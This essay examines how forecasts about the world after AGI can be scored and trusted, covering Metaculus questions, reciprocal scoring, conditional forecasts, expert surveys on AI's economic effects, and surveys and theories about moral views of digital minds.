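People who forecast next month's inflation can learn from their scores within weeks, but those who forecast the world five years after AGI may wait a decade for a score or never get one. Metaculus' question series also offer no prize money or medals, only a leaderboard for fun.

A prize would help less than one might expect. If a forecaster could earn 5% a year on their savings, a $100 prize paid in ten years would be worth about $61 today. If there were also only a 50% chance that anyone would ever score the question, the prize's expected value today would be about $31. Careful work on such a question would still take at least as long as on a question about inflation.

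Extinction is the extreme case because nobody will be around to lose points. A forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of extinction, but who cares only about their score, should answer close to 0%, since the score will matter only if humans survive. The person who announced the series put their own "p(doom)" at around 60%, while the community prediction for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* has been 1% or 2%. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since doom could come more than five years after AGI. Many forecasters also sincerely think extinction is very unlikely, though the scoring system gives them no reason to find out whether they are wrong.

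Metaculus's good record is a reason to trust its forecasts only on other kinds of questions. For questions that resolved in 2021, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Metaculus opened in 2015, so those questions had been open for at most about six years, and none of them concerned a world with AGI.

The announcement recommends more or less deferring to the community on short-term questions about geopolitics, but checking the forecasters' reasoning on some long-term ones before trusting the numbers. That advice is sensible but hard to follow. By November 2025 the democracy question had 36 forecasters and no comments. In July 2026 the employment question had four comments. On the UBI question, Metaculus lists "Political inertia and legislative lag" among the factors that make a UBI more likely, which seems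 backwards. The organisers had planned an essay contest to get more detailed stories, but the announcement's author soon left Metaculus and thought the contest had become less likely.

### Letting AGI judge the answers

The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen has proposed questions that resolve shortly after AGI arrives instead of on a set date. People would forecast now, and evaluators would later settle the questions using AI systems that could answer them better than anyone can today.

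Such evaluators wouldn't need a 15-minute limit. They could read every law and budget relevant to a question, and judge thousands of questions by the same standard. They might also settle questions about the past that are too hard for us, such as how many lives a policy saved.

Having to guess what a much more capable mind would conclude is less of a problem for forecasters than it seems, because they can report what they believe even if the judge is never certain. Suppose you trust the judge to be well calibrated, and you think it is equally likely to give a claim an 80% or a 10% chance of being true. Your own probability should then be 45%, halfway between the two. If the evaluators score you by the squared difference between your answer and the judge's, 45% is also the best answer to give.

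Trust in the AI judge is harder to justify. The system judging whether any company dominates the world economy might have been built by the company that does. Gooen's evaluators could reduce this risk by using systems from several developers and publishing the instructions in advance, but that wouldn't help if one company controlled all the systems. Even an AGI also couldn't find the answer if the question's terms didn't determine it, for example if they left it unclear whether eleven million copies of one voter are one citizen.

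The proposal also doesn't shorten the wait. Until AGI comes, the organisers can't tell who is forecasting well or give those people's answers more weight, and the forecasters can't learn from their mistakes.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasters immediately. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the closer they get, the more they win. If everyone expects the other team to forecast as accurately as it can, everyone's best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people can converge on without talking to each other.

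But there can be other Schelling points. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too if they want to win. The method therefore depends on the forecasters believing that at least one of the others is conscientious, and that careful work will lead them all to the same answer.

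Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities about three and a half weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups with different ways to win prizes. One group could win by being close to what happened, another by being close to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier tournament, and a third by lottery.

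The researchers' main measure was error relative to the lottery group's average, where lower is better. A few very bad forecasts raised that average, so even the lottery group's median was negative, at −0.34. The median was −0.53 for the group scored on reality and −0.52 for the group scored on the panel, so scoring people on the panel worked about as well as scoring them on reality. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored on reality did slightly better.

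This shows that people will work for a score that doesn't depend directly on the outcome. It's weaker evidence that the method would work for the years after AGI, because no panel has a record of forecasting institutions after AGI. The superforecasters on this panel had earned their reputation on questions with known answers and were competing for an accuracy prize, so participants had good reason to expect the panel to be close to the truth. It was, with a median error of −0.87.

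Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to match the other team's median even when they have good evidence that it is wrong. Suppose you have good evidence that a UBI is 60% likely, but expect the other team's median to be 25%. You would expect to score better by answering 25%, because an answer of 60% would be 35 points off. Karger and colleagues reply that accomplished forecasters are usually well calibrated, and that large teams will rarely miss useful evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only about a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. But forecasters' chances of making the same mistaken assumption aren't independent. If both teams assume that governments will respond to AGI roughly as they responded to past unemployment, they can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong.

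In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend also using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, alongside ordinary accuracy scores. They acknowledge that the gains in information might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

Organisers can also score people on earlier events. One related Metaculus question is whether a G7 country will have a publicly funded UBI pilot covering at least 25,000 people before 2031. Forecasters gave that a 25% chance in November 2025. Someone who does well on this question probably understands the politics of basic income, but may still know very little about what a government will do when most of its citizens can't find work.

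### When a condition looks like a cause

Forecasting sites can also collect one estimate for a future in which a government adopts some policy and another for a future in which it doesn't. Metaculus calls this a conditional pair. After the government decides, the administrators annul the estimate for the future that didn't happen and score the other one. The difference between the two estimates may not be the effect of the policy.

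Suppose the world after AGI will be either orderly or disorderly, with equal probability. Governments introduce a UBI in 40% of orderly worlds and 10% of disorderly ones. They also set up an AI regulator in 80% of orderly worlds and 20% of disorderly ones, and the regulator has no effect at all on whether there is a UBI. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, there would be:

| | With a regulator | Without a regulator |
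|---|---|---|
| Orderly | 400 worlds, 160 with a UBI | 100 worlds, 40 with a UBI |
| Disorderly | 100 worlds, 10 with a UBI | 400 worlds, 40 with a UBI |
| Total | 500 worlds, 170 with a UBI (34%) | 500 worlds, 80 with a UBI (16%) |

The chance of a UBI is 34% in worlds with a regulator and 16% in worlds without one, and a forecaster who gives those answers is correct. But setting up a regulator would not make a UBI more likely. The chance is 40% in orderly worlds and 10% in disorderly ones, with or without a regulator. The two forecasts differ only because worlds with a regulator are more likely to be orderly.

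A conditional forecast can suggest the opposite of a policy's real effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who is sure that a mask mandate would reduce deaths from COVID-19. The forecaster may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose one when the epidemic is severe. Similarly, poverty after AGI might be higher in countries with a UBI even if the payments reduce poverty, because the countries that lost the most jobs would be the most likely to introduce one.

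The same caution applies to the condition in the series' title, so the 25% estimate for a UBI five years after AGI isn't an estimate of what AGI would cause. Metaculus users say a war over Taiwan or strong US government regulation could affect when AGI arrives, and either could also affect whether governments can afford a UBI or want one. The estimate also assumes that humans survive. If competent governments make both survival and a UBI more likely, leaving out the futures where everyone dies raises the estimate.

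To estimate the effect of a policy, Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if a government adopted it immediately and everything else stayed the same for the moment. Forecasters then don't have to consider what sort of world would have led to the policy. The researchers tried this with two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters, who estimated American deaths from COVID-19 under various policies. They used reciprocal scoring because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies the government didn't adopt.

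The word "immediately" matters because if the policy starts a year from now, forecasters have to imagine every state the world might be in by then and average over them. Nobody can immediately adopt a policy for the world after AGI, because AGI isn't here yet. But forecasters could still estimate how a policy adopted today, such as a public fund that buys shares in AI companies, would change the chance of a UBI five years after AGI.

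## Expert panels asked about the economy under fast AI progress

Metaculus relies on volunteers, and few of them have answered its questions about the economy after AGI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) paid people to answer similar questions about the United States, and respondents took eight hours on average. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The paper usually combines the company employees and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts". The Clark Center's panel of well-known economists had earlier agreed that AI would raise productivity, but most members were unsure by how much.

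*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the 69 as "leading economists". That description is generous, since only two came from the study's own category of well-known economists and 63% had never published in one of the field's top five journals. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and people willing to spend a whole day on AI forecasts may think differently from those who aren't.

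### Three levels of AI progress

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Some of the details were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Helps labs make rapid advances in solar cells or fusion parts | Shortens years of research to months or days |
| Programming | Half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Nearly all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
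| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do the dishes in any American home as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not companies are using it yet. The rapid scenario is therefore close to AGI. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, the economists gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. For rapid progress alone, the group averages ranged from 12.6% among superforecasters to 18.1% among the public.

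These probabilities are already somewhat out of date. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run labs. By late 2026, however, AI systems had proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics and computer science. AI agents also often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly at the slow scenario's level in programming, or beyond it. The rapid scenario also requires robot plumbers and AI systems that can run a film studio, so these results don't show that it is on course.

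Experts may have started to change their minds while the survey was still running. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a separate group that answers monthly surveys, received a shorter version between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study. The two surveys had different participants, so this isn't proof of a shift. LEAP's economists gave the same median growth forecast as those in the main study, 2.5% a year up to 2030, even though they thought rapid progress was more likely.

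### What the economists forecast for 2050

The next table shows the economists' median forecasts. For the first three quantities, the brackets show the range that the median economist thought 80% likely to contain the true value. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Latest figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, after rapid progress |
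|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% (0.4–5.0%) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% (50.0–65.0%) | 55.0% (45.5–61.0%) |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% (69.0–80.2%) | 80.0% (69.9–85.2%) |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even the changes forecast under rapid progress have precedents. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the richest tenth of Americans last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939, and that the economy last grew faster than 3.5% a year over a decade from 1992 to 2001. Karger and colleagues put growth under rapid progress at "around 4%" in their abstract because they combine the economists' forecasts with those of the AI experts.

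The economists expect companies to adopt AI very slowly. Under rapid progress, their median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 24% of American work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. So twenty years after AI can outdo people at most tasks, people would still do more than a third of their work without it. In their written explanations, economists often cited the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and power to slow growth. They forecast that the labour share will fall to 45%, whereas in Restrepo's model it eventually falls to zero.

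The overall medians obscure a split between forecasters who expected fast growth and those who did not. Sixteen economists thought rapid progress would bring growth of at least 5% a year by 2030. Their median forecast was that participation would fall to 46.6% by 2050, compared with 58% among the other economists. The gap was wider among superforecasters, at 30% against 59%, though only ten expected such fast growth.

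The headline figures also depend on how Karger and colleagues weighted the answers. They gave extra weight to experienced and North American economists because younger and European ones were more likely to take part. Without the weights, the forecasts for 2050 after rapid progress would be 4.0% growth instead of 3.5%, and 58% participation instead of 55%. With so few economists, a handful of people can move a median by several points.

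### Where the uncertainty comes from

An economist might be unsure about future growth because they don't know how capable AI will become, or because they don't know what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions and divided up the total variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are. For this purpose they merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one. For growth up to 2030, the result was:

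| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Differences between the scenarios could have explained much more of the variance. In an imaginary example from the study, one forecaster expects 8% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, another expects 6% and 2.4%, and both are fairly sure of these figures, so differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. The real economists gave medians of 3.3% for rapid progress, 2.6% for moderate and 2.0% for slow, with wide ranges, so the scenarios overlapped heavily.

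By this measure, learning which scenario will happen would hardly help an economist forecast growth. On average, it would reduce the standard deviation from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46. Learning that progress will be rapid would make the economists less sure about growth, raising the standard deviation to 1.98. Their uncertainty is mainly about things other than capability, such as how quickly firms will adopt AI, whether new jobs will replace the old ones and how governments will react. Some of it has nothing to do with AI. About four fifths of the 78.7% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, and even in ordinary times economists can't foresee recessions and wars five years ahead.

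Karger and colleagues also conclude from the gap between 16.1% and 0.3% that economists disagree mainly about economics rather than AI. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. The survey's dates make Karger and colleagues' conclusion weaker than it looks. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers 2025 to 2029. Abilities that AI gains in late 2030 can't affect growth in those years, although earlier progress toward them might.

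The second growth question covers 2045 to 2049, and differences between the scenarios again explain only about 5% of the variance. But by then the scenarios are a poor guide to what AI can do. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in all three scenarios. Another forecast high growth in all three because AI might take off between 2030 and 2050. The method counts disagreement between economists about AI progress after 2030 as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people reading the same scenario can also imagine different AI abilities, though they think the effect was small.

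Disagreement matters more for the forecasts of labor force participation. It accounts for about 40% of the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2050 and more than 60% in the AI experts' forecasts. Many of the AI experts are fairly confident about the future of work, but they expect different outcomes.

### Growth of 3.5% or 7.4%

Metaculus' forecasters and the economists answered different questions about economic growth. The forecasters expected growth of 7.4% a year five years after AGI, more than twice the economists' 3.5%. The median economist gave growth only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 7.0%, even after rapid AI progress.

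Metaculus asked about the whole world, while the economists forecast growth in the United States, which has recently been slightly slower than world growth. That explains only a little of the gap, and the dates may explain much more. If the abilities in the rapid scenario arrive at the end of 2030, then "five years after" is about 2035, and nobody asked the economists about the 2030s. One of them thought that AI would have had most of its effect on output by 2050. In that case both groups could be right, with growth of 7% in 2035 and 3.5% in the late 2040s.

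The groups also had different instructions about catastrophes. Metaculus' forecasters leave out futures where AGI has caused extinction, whereas Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter growth of −100% for any outcome where human economic activity ceases. This makes little difference if a respondent gives such an outcome a 10% chance, because their overall median is still the 44th percentile of the outcomes without a catastrophe. At a 40% chance, the median falls to the 17th percentile. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 40% if AGI arrives.

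The rapid scenario requires AI to be as cheap as a human professional, but AI can pass Metaculus' main test for AGI without being that cheap. Cheaper AI should mean faster growth, so this difference by itself should push the figures in the other direction, with the economists giving the higher one.

Some real disagreement about growth probably remains between AI experts and economists, because the AI experts answered the same question as the economists and gave a median of 5.3%. In LEAP, the AI experts' median was 6.0% and the economists' was 4.0%.

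### Old statistics for a new economy

Nearly all the questions are about figures that the American government or another established source already publishes. This should make the forecasts easy to score, but they show little about whether the institutions behind the figures will last. For example, respondents forecast what share of household wealth the richest tenth of households would own, but not whether courts would still enforce ownership. If AI systems came to own 95% of everything and households owned the other 5%, the economists' forecast that the richest tenth would hold 80% of household wealth could still be exactly right.

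The instructions for extreme cases can lead respondents to give the same answer for very different economies. The researchers told respondents to enter an unemployment rate of 0% if they thought that nobody would be working or looking for work. Someone who expected every jobseeker to find work would enter the same number. Respondents could explain their answers in writing, but a median doesn't include those explanations.

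The researchers also flagged answers outside certain limits, such as a labour share below 25%, participation below 25%, or more than 90% of wealth held by the richest tenth. They asked the experts to check these answers for mistakes and let them keep any they intended. This is a sensible way to catch typing errors, but the researchers would also have emailed an economist who agreed with Restrepo and entered a labour share of 10% for 2050 to query the answer. The survey also displayed past figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to them.

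Some respondents noticed that the questions might stop making sense. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among those who expected the fastest growth, some doubted that GDP would still be relevant and some thought the United States might no longer exist. Others weren't sure whether economic activity in space would count as American. One economist, who put growth at 20% in the best case, called such numbers "somewhat meaningless".

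The ranges give a little evidence about how economists treated the possibility of collapse. An economist who gave the end of human economic activity more than a 10% chance should have entered −100% as the 10th percentile for growth. The median economist entered 1.0% for 2050, even under rapid progress. Perhaps most of them consider a collapse unlikely, but they may also have answered as if it couldn't happen. At least one wrote that they had left major wars and pandemics out of their 2030 forecast because they were unlikely.

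### What six policies would do

Karger and colleagues also asked about the effects of six policies. Respondents forecast growth and participation if the United States adopted none of them, and again if it adopted exactly one by the end of 2026. They had to ignore the circumstances that might lead a government to adopt the policy, so the answers should reflect only the policy's effects.

The table shows the economists' median estimates for 2030 under rapid progress, in percentage points, and how many people in each group supported the policy.

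| Policy | Effect on growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers whose industries are likely to automate | +0.2 | +1 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Federal AI programme costing about $120 billion a year | +0.2 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
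| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +2 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The economists don't judge policies by these two effects alone. They expect the job guarantee to raise participation the most, yet it has the least support. Most support better unemployment insurance even though they expect it to change neither figure, some because they think it would keep society stable.

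Participation may also be a poor measure of success in this scenario. A job guarantee raises it almost automatically, since anyone who takes a government job counts as part of the labour force, even if an AI system could do the job better. A basic income lowers it by letting people give up work they do only for the money. That is a serious problem while the economy needs their work, but less of one if machines can do it. The economists' median estimate was that a basic income would lower participation by two percentage points, with or without rapid progress. One of them expected a smaller effect under rapid progress, because people would be much richer and $1,000 would matter less to them.

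The survey shows much less about which policies governments will choose. The median economist gave a basic income a 0.4% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress would eventually make a basic income inevitable, but the researchers didn't ask how likely it was by any later date. The economists therefore gave no figure to compare with Metaculus' estimate for five years after AGI.

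## Forecasts of moral change and of rights for digital minds

If some AI systems turn out to be digital minds, with experiences of their own, people will have to decide how to treat them, including whether they deserve wages. Economists can forecast wages without answering that question.

A forecaster could predict that by 2060 most adults will think it wrong to make a digital mind suffer, which is a forecast about belief. Another could predict that by then the law will punish anyone who does it, which is a forecast about rules. Neither forecast implies that making a digital mind suffer is wrong, which is a moral judgement.

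### Belief, rules and moral truth

Laws can differ from what people believe. Britain's Parliament abolished hanging for murder in the 1960s, although most of the public wanted to keep it. The law treats companies as persons that can own property and sign contracts, although hardly anyone thinks a company can feel pain. Governments might give AI systems similar rights to make business easier, whatever people thought about the systems' inner lives.

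People who disagree about morality can still agree on forecasts of moral beliefs and rules. The philosopher John Danaher notes in *Axiological Futurism* (2021) that even someone who believes in eternal moral truths has to accept that people's awareness of them changes. Most societies once held that slaves and women were morally inferior to men who owned property, and that view lost most of its support over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Anyone can describe that change, or try to predict the next one, without a theory of what makes such a change an improvement.

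The exception is someone who expects better reasoning to bring opinion closer to the moral truth. Suppose two people think there is a 30% chance that, by 2060, good arguments will have led most people to the truth about digital minds. If that doesn't happen, they put the chance that most people will support rights for digital minds at 40%. One of them is 90% sure that digital minds deserve rights, and should put the overall chance of majority support at 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%, or 55%. The other is only 10% sure, and should put it at 31%. Their forecasts would be further apart if they expected a "long reflection" on humanity's values, and closer together if they thought values spread mainly by helping the people who hold them compete.

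### What 67 specialists expected

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about digital minds in early 2025. They recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and professional contacts, and approached people who had published on consciousness or AI welfare. Eighteen participants specialised in digital minds, 18 in AI research or policy, and seven were professional forecasters. Twenty were philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four claimed no specific expertise.

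The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create one at some point. The median chance of this happening was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants counted only minds that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. Most thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI.

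For the questions about society, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040, and to forecast the world ten years after its creation. This assumption made their answers comparable, since someone imagining a simulated human brain in 2090 might expect a very different public reaction. But the median participant put the chance of any digital mind existing by 2040 below 50%, so these forecasts describe a future that many of them didn't expect.

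| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% | 62.5% |
| Share who think digital minds should have basic protection from harm | 50% | 51.7% |
| Share who think they should also have civil rights, such as owning themselves | 30% | 32.3% |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% | 43.5% |
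| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds persistently claim to deserve legal protection | 80% | 68.8% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 persistently claim to deserve civil rights | 70% | 57.4% |

The 30% for civil rights is a share of citizens, not a probability. Only a tenth of the participants expected a majority of citizens to support civil rights. Participants disagreed most about political attention, where answers had a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points.

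"Citizens" here means biological human adults in countries where digital minds exist, so digital minds' opinions wouldn't count even if a country gave them citizenship. That could leave out a lot of opinion, because the median participant expected digital minds' combined welfare capacity to match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind.

Caviola and Saad asked what citizens would believe about protection and civil rights, not whether any parliament would grant them, so none of these figures is a forecast of the law. Some participants warned that the law and people's behaviour might lag behind opinion, as with farm animals, since people sometimes condemn factory farms but keep eating the meat. Rights could also come before opinion changed. One participant doubted that humans would grant rights that required sacrifices out of kindness, but thought that giving AI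 systems rights to own property and make contracts could make people safer from AI and improve the systems' welfare.

These forecasts would be hard to score even if everything went as Caviola and Saad stipulated. Nobody has a reliable test for subjective experience in a computer, so people might never agree on when the first digital mind appeared, and therefore on when the ten years began. A pollster could still easily find out how many people believed in digital minds in 2050.

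### How far to trust the sample

Caviola and Saad admit that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important. Most participants had some connection to communities that take the subject seriously, such as effective altruism and AI safety. These communities may be echo chambers, or they may attract people who already cared about digital minds. Thinking hard about digital minds may also give people good reasons to worry about them, in which case the participants' views would result partly from knowing more.

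The survey contains some signs of the problem. Specialists in digital minds gave a median chance of 50.5% that one would exist by 2040, compared with 35% for academics from other fields and 15% for professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad also asked participants to predict their own group's median answer, and based part of the participants' pay on accuracy. The AI researchers and policy experts predicted 32% on average, but their group's median was 50%. They may have pictured a typical colleague rather than one who would take this survey, although Caviola and Saad suggest other explanations, such as people keeping quiet about short timelines.

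The bias may not be very large, at least in the forecasts of timing. Caviola and Saad compare their results with another 2025 survey, of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of AI with subjective experience was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and the public's was 30% and 60%. This comparison is a useful check on the dates but not on the forecasts of public opinion, which about a quarter of Caviola and Saad's participants didn't answer.

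In a forum post about the results, Caviola and Saad report that Saad gives about a 60% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, below the median of 90%.

They put particular weight on the participants' written reasons, partly because the subject is speculative. This makes sense, because readers who don't know who is missing from the sample can't correct its median, but they can still judge the arguments. Participants thought people might come to care about digital minds because of friendships or romances with them, because digital minds, unlike animals, could argue their own case, or because a richer society could be more generous. They also gave reasons to expect resistance, including religious beliefs about the soul, fear of AI, and companies training their systems not to claim any feelings.

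One suggestion was that economic interests could determine whether people believe AI systems are digital minds. Someone whose business runs on AI workers may think that a digital mind would have rights, but not want the workers to have any. The easiest way to reconcile the two is to conclude that the workers aren't digital minds. If many people reason like this, support for rights "if digital minds exist" could be high even though hardly any AI system receives them.

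### What the American public expects

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has asked the public similar questions in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, analysed 2021 and 2023 answers from 2,401 American adults. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, was widespread. They rated six statements about that future from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

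The last column shows the share of the variation in each rating that Pauketat and colleagues could account for using respondents' backgrounds, politics and views about AI.

| In this future, to what extent... | Mean rating | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| do people use AI systems as research subjects? | 3.43 | 15% |
| do people exploit them for their labour? | 3.25 | 12% |
| is it important to reduce the share that are unhappy? | 3.05 | 27% |
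| is their welfare an important social issue? | 2.94 | 35% |
| is advocacy for their rights necessary? | 2.93 | 40% |
| do people treat them cruelly? | 2.79 | 22% |

The public and the specialists both seem to expect a divided society. A more exact comparison isn't possible, because a rating of 2.94 can't be turned into a share of citizens or a probability.

Some of the ratings aren't really forecasts either. Respondents can rate how far people will use AI systems as research subjects by predicting behaviour, but to rate whether advocacy for AI rights will be "necessary", they have to judge what ought to happen. This may be why respondents' characteristics explain 40% of the variation in the ratings for advocacy but only 15% for research.

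The AIMS surveys also show how much survey results depend on who answers. For the 2024 wave, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a sample that closely matched the US census with one from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for studies. The Prolific sample was recruited using the site's "representative sample" option, but the two samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the sample that matched the census, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% in the Prolific sample. A survey of 67 people whom the organisers found largely through their own networks could be much more sensitive to recruitment than a national survey.

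Poll results also depend on wording. Caviola and Saad cite one study in which about 25% of people thought AI could ever have "real feelings", and another in which 38% thought AI sentience was possible. The forecast that 60% of citizens will believe in digital minds isn't tied to a particular poll question, so it could turn out right with one wording and wrong with another. In the "real feelings" study, participants also imagined that every relevant expert was certain some very humanlike AI systems had subjective experience. Most still doubted that the systems would have much of it, which is some reason to think 60% is too high.

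In a small test of whether specialists understand the public, the Sentience Institute's researchers predicted the results of the 2021 survey before collecting the data. Pauketat and colleagues report that the public saw more mind in AI, and showed more moral concern for it, than the researchers had expected. Caviola and Saad's participants could be making a similar mistake when they expect most citizens to underestimate how much digital minds can suffer or benefit.

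Most Americans with an opinion already favour banning the development of sentient AI. Support among them rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Only eight of the 65 specialists who answered a similar question thought that a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 would be bad. If governments imposed a ban and it worked, most of the forecasts about rights would never apply.

### Mapping the values people could hold

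Danaher proposes mapping the range of values that future societies could hold and the paths by which they might move from one set to another, without trying to predict exactly which values will prevail. He calls this axiological futurism, after axiology, the theory of what is good and bad. Danaher thinks many writers on the future lack this sort of imagination, because they expect enormous changes in technology but assume that people will still care about roughly the same things.

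Danaher divides a moral theory into four parts: what is good or bad, what is right or wrong, who can be benefited or harmed (moral patients), and who can act rightly or wrongly (moral agents). He focuses on what is good or bad, and for whom, because he thinks this largely determines what people consider right. For example, someone who doesn't think animals can be harmed won't think they owe animals anything.

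Most people regard young children as moral patients but not moral agents, so we protect them without letting them vote or holding them responsible for crimes. A society could treat digital minds the same way, which would fit the specialists' forecast of more support for protection than for civil rights. It could also treat AI systems as agents but not patients, making them liable for the damage they cause while letting their owners delete them at will. Caviola and Saad's questions about protection and civil rights mostly don't cover that possibility.

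Some people object that no one can imagine a morality other than that of their own time. Danaher replies that historians and anthropologists regularly imagine other moralities. A historian of science can work out what it was like to believe that the sun goes round the earth without sharing the belief, and a forecaster can do the same with unfamiliar values. Danaher grants that feeling the pull of those values may be harder than describing them, so the objection is stronger against people who want to find out which future values are best.

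This reply works well for past values, since historians have letters, laws and sermons to correct them, but there are no such records from 2060. People could also hold a vast range of values, and mapping that range doesn't show how likely each one is. Danaher accepts this, and says that he is offering scenario planning rather than precise forecasts. Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, argues that the field should concentrate on disagreements and on comparing different sets of values. That seems right for digital minds, because nearly all the evidence so far points to a society that disagrees about them.

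### Stories in which technology changes morality

Techno-moral scenarios are stories meant to explain how a new technology might move people from one set of values to another, which a map of possible values doesn't do. According to a project page from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, ordinary scenarios often deal with moral questions haphazardly, leave out controversy, and treat people's morals as if technology couldn't affect them.

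*Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, 2009) develops a method to avoid these faults, using the example of a pill against obesity. The method relies on the fact that people tend to have the same arguments about each new technology, recurring patterns that the paper calls the "grammar" of such debates. A writer uses the grammar to work out what people will argue about and how the arguments might change their morals, then writes several alternative scenarios.

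A short scenario about the pill might go like this:

1. At first, many people think of body weight as partly a matter of self-control.
2. A company starts selling the pill. Supporters promise fewer heart attacks, and critics warn of side effects. Critics call the pill cheating, and supporters answer that nobody says this about glasses.
3. Critics complain that only the rich can afford it, so the government agrees to pay.
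4. Once nearly everyone can have the pill, being overweight looks like a choice. Insurers ask why they should pay for the illnesses of people who refuse it, and what began as a right to treatment becomes something close to a duty.

In an alternative version, doctors discover a serious side effect at step 3, the pill stays rare, and nobody comes to see taking it as a duty. People hear the same arguments in both versions but are persuaded by different ones.

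Effective weight-loss drugs went on sale in the 2020s, and people have argued about their side effects, whether using them is cheating, and who should pay for them. These arguments were probably much easier to foresee than their outcomes.

Researchers have used the method on other subjects. *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, 2011) presents a scenario about medical nanotechnology and the moral rules for experiments on people. *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality* (Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink) does the same for tests of genetic susceptibility to common diseases.

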